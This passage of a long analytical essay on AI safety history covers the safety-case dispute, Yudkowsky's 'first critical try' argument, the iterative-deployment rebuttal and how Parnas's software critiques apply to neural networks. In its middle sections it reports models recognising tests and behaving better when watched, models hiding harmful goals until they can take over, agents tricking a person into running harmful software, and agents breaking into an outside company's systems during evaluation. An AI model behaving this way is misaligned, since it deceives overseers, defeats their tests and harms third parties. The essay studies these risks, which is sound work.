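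### The dispute over safety cases

Khlaaf and West made a more serious charge in 2025, accusing AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they meant using the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. Their main example is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. A safety case for a railway crossing might list every way a train could arrive while the barriers were up, explain what prevents each one, and show that the remaining risk is below an agreed limit.

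The limit can be a number, as in the safety integrity levels engineers use to state how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The table shows the highest failure rate allowed at each level, and roughly how many trials in a row would have to succeed to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate when needed | Successful trials required |
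|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, a condition that SDI's testers could not have met.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have reversed the order of safety work. Engineers first agree on a target, then use a safety case to show that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Companies have also proposed to argue that their models will not undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but without defining these terms precisely or giving an acceptable probability. They rely on "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful output, instead of systematically searching for hazards in a particular use. Khlaaf and West fear that military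 officials will approve systems that do not meet defence standards because the terms sound familiar.

People who write safety cases for AI can answer part of this. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and one of the works Khlaaf and West criticise, proposed several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe and that the controls around it would prevent one even if it tried. The argument from inability depends little on the specific use, because a model that cannot carry out a dangerous task will not do so in any setting.

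This answer is reasonable while models are weak, but it becomes harder to defend as they improve. Testers may also overlook an ability that a model already has. Nor does it answer the objection about thresholds, because the same company chooses the acceptable level of risk and decides whether it has met it.

Khlaaf and West are less persuasive when they separate safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Software safety researchers, including Smith and Leveson, have long studied mistakes about goals. But Khlaaf and West are right that a system can also be dangerous while doing exactly what its makers intended.

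### Why the citations are missing

*Concrete Problems* gives one reason for looking beyond an older safety field. The paper praises engineers who had mathematically verified the American aircraft collision-avoidance system, but says their work had not focused much on modern machine learning, for which such proofs are often not feasible. This explains only part of why AI safety rarely cited the earlier critics, because Smith and Parnas had also written about the limits of proofs, and Leveson's methods do not depend on proofs.

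A second explanation is that AI safety began with a different fear. In his first chapter, "If We Succeed", Russell worries mainly about a machine that achieves its objective too well. He gives the example of social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks, which learn to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. When he recalls the failure of expert systems, he writes that "the machines just weren't smart enough". The critics had seen the same technology as a reason to keep computers out of decisions about war. Russell's fear is documented, but the claim that it led him to pass over the critics is an inference. The explanation doesn't fit *Concrete Problems* well, because that paper deals with poor design and with small accidents as well as larger ones.

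The field also had different founders and forums. *AI Risk Bibliography Draft* lists early works from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. *Concrete Problems* cites this "Futurist Community", including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose later argument about a first critical try resembles Parnas's. Informal posts by two of the paper's authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, inspired parts of it, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk. These connections are documented, but it is an inference that they kept the critics out of view. It is probably the best general explanation, since researchers tend to cite what their colleagues are discussing. The separation was not complete, since one of the early articles in the bibliography appeared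 in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

CPSR's decline may have made its work easier to miss, because the organisation had turned from weapons to privacy before this literature appeared. This is also an inference, and it does not explain the absence of Perrow and Leveson, since a new edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* came out in 1999 and Leveson published a major book, *Engineering a Safer World*, in 2011.

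AI researchers may also have treated reliability as a capability that better models would provide, and used "safety" only for other dangers. Khlaaf and West cite a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building things such as "reliable power plants". To a safety engineer, a power plant's reliability is closely tied to its safety. But a politician's speech is poor evidence of why researchers chose their references, so this explanation is inferred as well. *Concrete Problems* is evidence against it, because one of its five research problems is making systems reliable on unfamiliar data.

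The last explanation is AI safety's distance from military questions. *Concrete Problems* cites the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which Suchman signed, but under "abuse", which it treats separately from accidents. Russell's book also discusses these weapons in a chapter on the misuses of AI. This division can make it easy to overlook cases like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which were accidents with weapons that nobody was misusing. The division is documented, but it is only an inference that it discouraged anyone from reading the critics. Russell did have some contact with military matters. He mentions attending a Defense Department meeting in 2014, and he worked on software that analyses seismic signals to help monitor the nuclear test ban.

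### Borrowing from safety engineering

Some later work draws openly on accident research. *Safety Engineering*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, takes lessons from the management of aircraft and nuclear power plants and recommends books by Leveson and Perrow. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's literature, cites a 2004 paper on high-reliability organisations that Leveson co-wrote. These links do not show how much the older research has changed anyone's methods.

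In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run, the kind that produces the most capable models, could continue. Such a rule would make the safety case a condition of approval again, which was one of its traditional functions. A good case might also be easier to write for a training run than for a general-purpose model, because the developer knows which computers the run uses, what the model can reach from them and who can stop it, and so can list specific hazards. Someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and Khlaaf and West, following Starr, would leave that decision to democratic institutions.

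## 2008–2026: The first critical try in AI alignment

A developer who writes a safety case for a new AI model has to rely partly on tests of weaker ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such tests will be least reliable when developers need them most. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he warned that an AI might appear to work during development and fail once its circumstances changed. He published a fuller argument, "AGI Ruin", in 2022. MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded, keeps a revised version on its website. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

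### Three premises and a fourth

The argument has three main premises:

1. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is unable to do irreversible harm.
2. An AI that could do such harm would be in a different situation, and the differences would affect its behaviour.
3. If the AI turned out to have harmful goals in that situation, nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky calls the first time an AI has this power the "first critical try". If the premises are true, the methods for controlling AI must work that time, even though nobody will have tested them under the same conditions.

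The first premise is almost true by definition, since a test that could kill everyone is not safe. The third depends on whether an AI could ever overpower humanity. Yudkowsky thinks one could, for example by designing microscopic machines and persuading someone to assemble the first of them. Someone who thinks no AI could overpower humanity can reject the argument at the third premise.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, illustrates it with a colleague called Bob, whom people are considering making dictator of their country. They first let him play dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still stop him and refuse him the job. Once he commands an army, he will have options he lacked in the trial.

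Some problems may also be absent from weaker systems. A model has to be fairly capable, for example, before it can deliberately deceive its developers. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky guesses that deception might appear about midway through the sequence of problems, in which case about half of them would first appear in models that could already deceive. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still worked in a much more capable model.

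These premises show only that the decisive test is missing. Yudkowsky's prediction of disaster also depends on a fourth premise, that nobody understands AI well enough to make up for the missing test with theory. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he expects today's methods to fall short even of that standard.

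### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument with comparisons from engineering. "AGI Ruin" likens a powerful AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps the reaction under control. In May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which examines three historical cases in detail. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

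The first is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s. NASA's engineers would not be able to reach it, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander never received another message and the engineers could not repair it.

The second is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had slowly leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce 11 months of weightless flight on the ground.

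The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders had studied the First World War and expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans came through too quickly for France to respond, and France fell before its commanders could use what they had learned.

"AGI Ruin", the 2026 essay and the book's supplements on testing and warning signs make no comparison to SDI and do not cite Parnas. Their closest comparison is the Maginot Line, another expensive defence against an enemy who could study it and choose where to attack, but Yudkowsky took that example from military history, not from the dispute over SDI. *AI safety mindset*, another text in the same literature, takes its idea of an intelligent adversary from computer security and quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.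 The arguments in these texts closely resemble Parnas's, but there is no documented evidence that they derive from his.

The space probes are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for six years before the fatal update, which is an impressive first try. Yudkowsky acknowledges that most space probes succeed, and attributes this to the engineers' exact knowledge of physics and their refusal to attempt projects they don't understand. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes but no sound theory. So the examples show that a first try is risky even for experts. The much stronger conclusion, that a first try with superintelligence would almost certainly fail, depends on the fourth premise.

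### Parnas's argument in the same form

Parnas's case against SDI fits the same three premises: engineers could test the software only in parts or by simulation, an enemy would make the real attack differ from the tests, and the battle would leave no time for repairs. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 warning about first use rested on much the same reasoning. The table compares Parnas's argument with the later one.

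| | Parnas on SDI | Yudkowsky and Soares on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic trial | None before a nuclear attack | None before an AI could defeat its makers |
| Repair after failure | No time during the battle | Nobody left who could carry it out |
| Source of opposition | An outside enemy | Possibly the AI itself |
| Moment of first use | An attack, which the operators would expect to notice | A level of ability that developers may pass unnoticed |
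| Who chooses the moment | The enemy | Mainly the developers |
| If nobody builds the system | The nuclear threat remains | This danger does not arise |
| Conclusion | Nobody could be confident that it would work | Present methods will almost certainly fail |

In both arguments, a realistic trial is impossible beforehand and repair is impossible afterwards. They differ most over the source of the opposition. SDI's software might have contained serious errors, but it would have had no goals of its own and would not have tried to pass a test. An AI with harmful goals might behave well because it is being tested, which would make a good result much weaker evidence than a successful simulation of SDI.

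Another difference is that AI developers may not know when their first real trial has begun, whereas SDI's operators would have known once missiles were on their way. An AI's power to do irreversible harm depends on a combination of abilities and on how well the rest of the world can defend itself. "AGI Ruin" adds that a capable AI might hide how capable it is.

AI developers can postpone a training run, which gives them an advantage over SDI's operators, who could not have postponed an attack. Yudkowsky replies that restraint by one company achieves little, because he expects about five others to have the same capability two years after the first. He thinks that even an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Engineering evidence can't settle this claim, because it concerns competition and politics.

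Parnas's conclusion is also easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He only had to show that nobody could have good grounds for confidence in SDI, although he sometimes claimed more. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know roughly how the untested case will turn out, and they need more evidence for that than the fact that it is untested.

### Models that recognise a test

The Heritage Foundation's defence of SDI's simulations depended on computers being unable to tell a test from the real thing. Developers can no longer assume this about AI. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

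In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study with OpenAI. The researchers examined the reasoning that models write out before they answer. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model recognised a test in this reasoning rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The figure is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention one only as a guess.

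In the same study, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. They then altered the model's written reasoning so that it either did or did not treat the situation as a test. The model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

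Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released later that month. An automated auditor tested the model in many invented situations, and in about 13 per cent of the transcripts the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with the idea of being tested, misbehaviour increased in some cases. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

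A calculation shows how much a test can weaken when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has harmful goals, and that such a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of tests if it took them for real situations. A model with good goals always passes. The developers run 100 independent tests and the model passes them all.

| Share of tests that a harmful model would recognise | Chance that it would pass all 100 | Remaining chance that the model has harmful goals |
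|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the model recognises every test, the developers have learned nothing from 100 passes. More tests of the same kind would not help.

Evaluation awareness is not itself a sign of harmful goals, just as a careful driver can recognise a driving test and drive much the same way the next day. The findings make good test results weaker evidence of safety, but they do not show that the models are dangerous.

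Developers can also gather evidence by monitoring models in ordinary use, making tests more realistic or looking for signs of deception inside the model, as Anthropic did. Yudkowsky warns that if developers train a model until a detector of bad thoughts stops reacting, they may partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. That is a good reason to keep some detectors out of training, but it doesn't make detectors useless. The book's supplement also considers tricking a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, but objects that a model foolish enough to believe this differs from one that has found a real opportunity. Even a good theory of how models think would have to remain true as their thinking changed.

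### More than one chance

Most AI companies rely on some form of iterative deployment. They release a model, watch how people use it, correct the faults and then release a somewhat more capable one. Parnas valued corrections in the field and wrote that engineers often cannot decide what a system should do "until we can play with the system". Engineers could not do this with SDI, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI.

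*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher's response to the book, makes the best case for this approach. The researcher agrees that AI could become powerful enough to cause an extinction-level disaster, but objects to the book's sharp line between "before" and "after". AI has improved rapidly but continuously, and its skills pass the human level at different times. One model might match a top hacker, a later one a top hacking team, and a still later one a national agency. People would have time to see which safety methods kept working as models improved, and would meanwhile be using AI to strengthen their defences.

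In this account, many generations of Bobs start as interns and slowly gain responsibility, rather than one Bob going straight from a mock town hall to a real dictatorship. For disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. The author considers this logically possible but very unlikely, and expects a series of failures of growing size, so if people still ended in disaster, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

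In the discussion below *A non-review*, one commenter replied that gradual change does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and those that kill them. To show how gradual progress might mislead developers, another imagined models that could reliably hide harmful goals from level 50 on a scale of ability but could not overpower humanity until level 90. Developers could catch and study deceptive models only below level 50, and those models would be unusually bad at deception. Methods developed by studying them would then have to work at level 90. Between those levels, models would appear well behaved, and developers might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

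For this to happen, models between the two levels would have to wait for more capable successors to act. The response called this doubtful, since a model would need to care about a distant takeover and identify with later models. The commenter answered that a model might be patient if it did not mind which model took over. Neither had direct evidence.

Iterative deployment is a strong answer to the view that nothing learned beforehand will be useful. Yudkowsky denies holding that view, and "AGI Ruin" says that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. The remaining disagreement is about how much of that learning will still apply. A commenter on *Irretrievability* called this a quantitative question that the essay could not answer, which seems right. Another participant in the debate observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. However, a colleague who is honest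 with ten dollars may not be honest with a billion, and analogies alone cannot establish which case is closer to AI.

Developers also hope that AI will help with safety research. If models can do years of such work in months, people might understand the problem much better before the first critical try. A commenter on *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's case, estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. The figure is a personal guess, but the reasoning is sensible, because those years would weaken the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a weak AI can give only limited help and a strong one cannot be trusted. There may be a useful range in between, especially for research that is easier to check than to do. But people would still have to decide when to trust work they could no longer check, and *Irretrievability*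 treats any such plan as part of the same single try.

The response to the book also complains that no evidence from today's models could change its authors' minds. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses a similar criticism, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. One commenter who shares their concern suggested some tests, such as models that almost never fail safety evaluations, or a complete explanation of how the old language model GPT-2 Small works. The commenter admitted that passing these tests would probably not change their overall view. The criticism is fair, because although the three premises can be true whatever today's models do, anyone who predicts near-certain disaster should be able to say what evidence would lower the estimate.

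### Warnings and the incidents of 2026

A failure in a weaker system is useful only if people can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, another of the book's supplements, gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew of three died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. According to the supplement, AI companies usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until it becomes rare, without finding out why it happened.

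Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the warnings will be clear, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. People may blame an accident on a criminal or a careless company, or conclude that the model was not clever enough. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that many people are waiting for more evidence before they support a halt, partly because the harm AI does now is much smaller than the harm its critics predict.

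Incidents in 2026 gave both sides evidence. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece by a former counterterrorism specialist, describes two of them. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to trick a person into running harmful software. In the other, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation. The developers eventually identified what had happened, published accounts and paused some of their training or testing.

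These events support the case for iterative deployment because they happened as its advocates would have predicted. The models misbehaved before they were powerful enough to escape punishment. Their failures were serious enough to attract attention and make companies interrupt profitable work, but did no large-scale irreversible harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares can point to other facts. The agents reached real organisations during evaluations, which are supposed to be the safe part of the process. In the OpenAI case, the company under attack disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A much more capable system might not have left as much time. OpenAI had to pause work again in September after another incident, so the first corrections had not been enough.

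The incidents are weak evidence about the first critical try, because the agents could not have defeated humanity even if they had wanted to. Both sides expected weaker models to fail visibly. But the incidents count against the idea that every model with harmful tendencies will hide them until it can win, though they are not evidence about models that succeeded in hiding.

Tracking whether each correction still works in later models would provide better evidence. Developers could record the cause they identified, the change they made and the result they expected in the next, more capable model, then let outsiders test that model in situations absent from its training. Corrections that regularly kept working across large gains in ability would greatly strengthen the case for learning step by step. If the same faults kept returning in forms that were harder to detect, that would support Yudkowsky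 and Soares's second premise better than comparisons with space probes can.

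## 2012–2026: Which of the old arguments hold for machine-learned systems

The critics of the 1980s mainly discussed hand-written programs, but much of the AI in today's disputes is machine-learned. It comes largely from research that grew rapidly after a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Such a network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No programmer chooses the weights, so arguments about programmers' mistakes may not apply to them.

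Parnas thought his own arguments applied to machine-learned systems. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017), he warned that AI methods can produce systems that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous". He thanked Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, the editor of *RISKS*, for suggestions on earlier drafts, which is documentary evidence that the column continued the old dispute.

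Parnas's main objection was to heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but have no theory behind them. People can use such rules safely because they generally notice when a rule recommends something stupid, whereas a computer carries it out. He accepted heuristics in two situations, when several answers are acceptable and when the heuristic only saves time in a search that will reach the right answer anyway. For example, a program that is going to search all ten archives can safely guess which to search first. Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile fits neither situation, so a program can't safely guess the answer. He put machine learning in the same class, writing that its algorithms are "heuristic and may fail in unusual situations".

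Two of Parnas's stories are about opponents, which a weapon has by definition. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student, built a box that played a coin-guessing game and consistently beat Parnas and his colleagues. It remembered an opponent's past moves and assumed that the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. A few years later, Parnas examined a thesis on a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them. He kept finding examples that made it fail. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, answered that the program "was not designed for antagonistic users".

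The column is much weaker on what learned systems can do. Parnas wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. He cited the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors as proof that computers still could not read like people. Neural networks now read such letters easily. In a reply printed in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he said he wanted programs based on "solid mathematical models". That is good advice for a heating system, which obeys known physics. But such models are often unavailable for the tasks where people most want machine learning, such as recognising a lorry, because nobody has an equation for what one looks like.

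Parnas did not join the newer campaign against autonomous weapons either. In the abstract of his talk *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2018), he mentions activists' fear of killer robots and writes, "My concerns are very different." He worried that AI techniques would make software even less trustworthy.

### Small changes that flip the answer

In 1985 Parnas contrasted amplifiers, in which a small change in input has a small effect, with programs, in which it may have a large one. A neural network looks more like the amplifier. Its arithmetic is mostly continuous, so a slight change to a picture changes the network's scores for "lorry" and "bus" only gradually. The output jumps at the last step, when the software picks the label with the highest score.

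In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that this resemblance is misleading. They found adversarial examples, inputs with barely visible changes that make a network give the wrong answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph that the network had labelled a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

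A simplified calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose a score depends on 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Someone changes every value by 0.01, which is nearly invisible:

- if the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04;
- if each change has the same sign as its weight, they add up, and the score moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

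The function is continuous in both cases but extremely steep in one direction. A tester who adds random noise to thousands of pictures will probably never try that direction, but an attacker can calculate it or find it by experiment. Success on nearby inputs is therefore reasonable evidence that the system tolerates accidental disturbances, but poor evidence that it tolerates deliberate ones.

The attack also works on physical objects. In 2018 researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier misclassify it as a speed limit sign. Training networks on adversarial examples helps against the kinds of attack used in training, but researchers have repeatedly broken proposed defences.

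Unfamiliar conditions can cause errors without any attacker. A network that recognises an upright motorcycle may not recognise one lying on the road after an accident, because its training pictures rarely showed motorcycles in that position. Unlike a program that runs out of memory at the 1,001st object, the network has no clear boundary for testers to check.

Parnas's argument about discontinuity therefore holds in a changed form. He was wrong to expect a sharp difference between continuous systems and computers, since a neural network is largely both. But his practical conclusion is still correct. Testers cannot safely infer how a system will behave between the cases they have tried, especially when an enemy chooses the next case.

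### Data in place of a specification

Parnas and Smith thought that SDI lacked a trustworthy specification. Machine learning makes it possible to build a program without a specification, which is useful when nobody can state the rules. In an example from Parnas's own column, early AI researchers asked people how they told an "8" from a "B", but the rules people gave never worked. A network can learn the distinction from labelled examples.

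The developers still have to decide what counts as success, and they do this through the choice of examples and of a reward, a number that training tries to increase. Suppose they train an air-defence program in simulation. It earns one point for destroying a hostile missile, loses 20 for destroying a friendly aircraft, and gets nothing for holding fire. If the chance that an object is a missile is *p*, firing has an expected reward of

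*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

Suppose a program gains one point for shooting down a hostile aircraft and loses 20 for shooting down a friendly one. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the expected reward for firing is positive when *p* is greater than 20/21, or about 95 per cent. With a penalty of five points, the program would learn to fire whenever *p* exceeded about 83 per cent. The penalty therefore determines how sure the weapon must be before it risks killing friendly aircrew, and the developers may have picked it because training went smoothly. Dobbe argues more generally that a reward function absorbs many dangerous situations without specifying any of them.

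Reviewers can read a written specification and ask why it does not mention the moon, but they will find it much harder to notice what is missing from ten million training examples. If the simulation in the example contained no airliners, the program would never have lost points for shooting one down.

Training data also have the same gap as the specification. A modern team could not collect pictures of secret Soviet decoys, just as SDI's programmers could not describe them. The team could generate thousands of imaginary decoys, which would probably make the network more robust, but these would be based on the team's own guesses.

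The old argument about specifications also holds for machine-learned systems, in a changed form. Developers can now build a system without a complete specification, but they still need one to judge whether the system is right. For a first battle against a secretive enemy, they would have neither the specification nor the data.

### Repair by retraining

Parnas wrote that military software became reliable only through corrections in the field. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, includes figures that illustrate this process. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six recorded stages of correction. Projecting this trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the reliability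 that aircraft require, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repair quickly removes common faults, but it cannot remove rare ones until they cause a failure.

Developers can repair a learned system by adding examples of its mistakes to the training data and training it again. This may take only hours, and nobody has to find a faulty line of code. But the same weights affect many answers, so retraining can also cause new mistakes. Suppose a network mislabels 500 of 10,000 test pictures, and after retraining it mislabels 400. It may have corrected 350 old mistakes and made 250 new ones. The total would improve, but a soldier who had learned when to distrust the old version would face 250 unfamiliar errors.

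Parnas observed in 1985 that programmers often create new problems when they correct old ones. Neural networks have the same problem. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually list the parts of the program that call the corrected routine and retest those first. Developers have no comparable list for a neural network, so they have to repeat all their tests and hope that the tests cover whatever changed.

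The argument about repair holds for any system whose first serious failure is catastrophic. Repair works well for a product in daily use whose owner can withdraw it. In May 2026, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The operators of a missile defence could not pause a war to make repairs. Faster retraining might help between attacks weeks apart, but not during a 30-minute attack.

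### What a proof can cover

By 1985, the programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Parnas was therefore too pessimistic about size, at least for programs that engineers design with proof in mind.

Proofs about neural networks began with much smaller systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a method they tested on 45 networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. Each unit can be on or off, so in principle there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. This is the explosion of cases that Parnas had described. Reluplex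 avoided examining most of them by reasoning about many at once.

One property was that the network should never report that the way is clear when an aircraft is approaching from directly ahead. The researchers proved properties like this one for many of the networks, found violations of other properties, and in some cases ran out of time. A proof covers every possible value within the stated ranges, which no number of tests can do.

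Newer tools can handle far larger networks, and a yearly competition among them has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But they usually verify only that no change below a certain size will alter the label of one particular photograph. This doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will recognise the same object from another angle. Large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights, and nobody knows how to write "does not endanger civilians" as a mathematical condition on them.

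Some researchers want to prove properties of a whole AI system instead of the network alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification in the model. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell, Szegedy, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. Nobody would need to understand the network if the verifier could check each plan before the AI carried it out.

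Smith's 1985 diagram has almost the same parts, and his objection applies directly, since somebody still has to show that the model is good enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) similarly argues that people cannot model bodies, societies and other complicated physical systems closely enough for strong guarantees. Dalrymple and his co-authors can reply that a model may include its own uncertainty and does not have to cover everything. Engineers already have good models of power grids and aircraft, so a guarantee may be feasible there. It seems much less feasible for a battlefield, where the model also has to describe the enemy.

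Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Such figures would help officials decide how much to trust a proof.

The argument that proofs could handle only tiny programs has failed. The argument that they depend on a specification and a model still holds.

### Programs that write programs

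Parnas called automatic programming a flattering name for a better programming language, and did not expect anything substantially different to become practical for systems with strict deadlines, such as SDI. Language models have since learned to write working programs from requests in ordinary English, and by 2026 many programmers used them every day.

Describing a program to a model in English differs from writing it in a programming language, because the model fills in what the description omits. A request such as "make a booking page for my restaurant" leaves out nearly everything a programmer needs to know, and the model adds what such pages usually contain. Smith had written that programs lacked the common sense that tells a supplier a refrigerator should not fling projectiles. Models now supply a good deal of it. They do so less reliably for unusual jobs, because few earlier programs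 resemble them, and SDI would have been the extreme case.

A model can also write a mathematical proof that its program is correct, and another program, such as Lean, can then check it. This largely answers Parnas's worry that nobody except the author would read a long proof, since the check covers every step and does not rely on trusting the author. The method already works for hard mathematics. Systems from Harmonic and ByteDance produced Lean proofs for most of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

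But the checker accepts any program that meets the written specification, so it would accept Smith's program, which gave 1 and 14 as the factors of 14. Anyone who ran that program would notice the mistake, but an officer reviewing ten thousand proved properties of a weapon might miss a similar mistake in one of them.

Parnas's low expectations of automatic programming have proved wrong in general. His reason for doubting that it would help SDI, that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification, does not depend on who or what writes the code.

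### How many tests are enough

If proofs leave a gap, developers have to rely on tests. A simple rule shows how much a perfect record is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent test. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

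(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. For fewer cases, the exact formula is slightly better.

America's ground-based interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of roughly 20 tests. Even if they had hit in every test, their true failure rate could have been as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, an attack with ten warheads, each met by one interceptor, would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one warhead through.

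Some civilian systems have to meet a far stricter standard. Suppose 100 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If each airliner has 100 faults that could destroy it, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each fault can be no more than about one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through tests would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of nonstop testing on one aircraft.

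Butler and Finelli chose a still harder example, a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such reliability. Their argument applies whether the program has written rules or trained weights.

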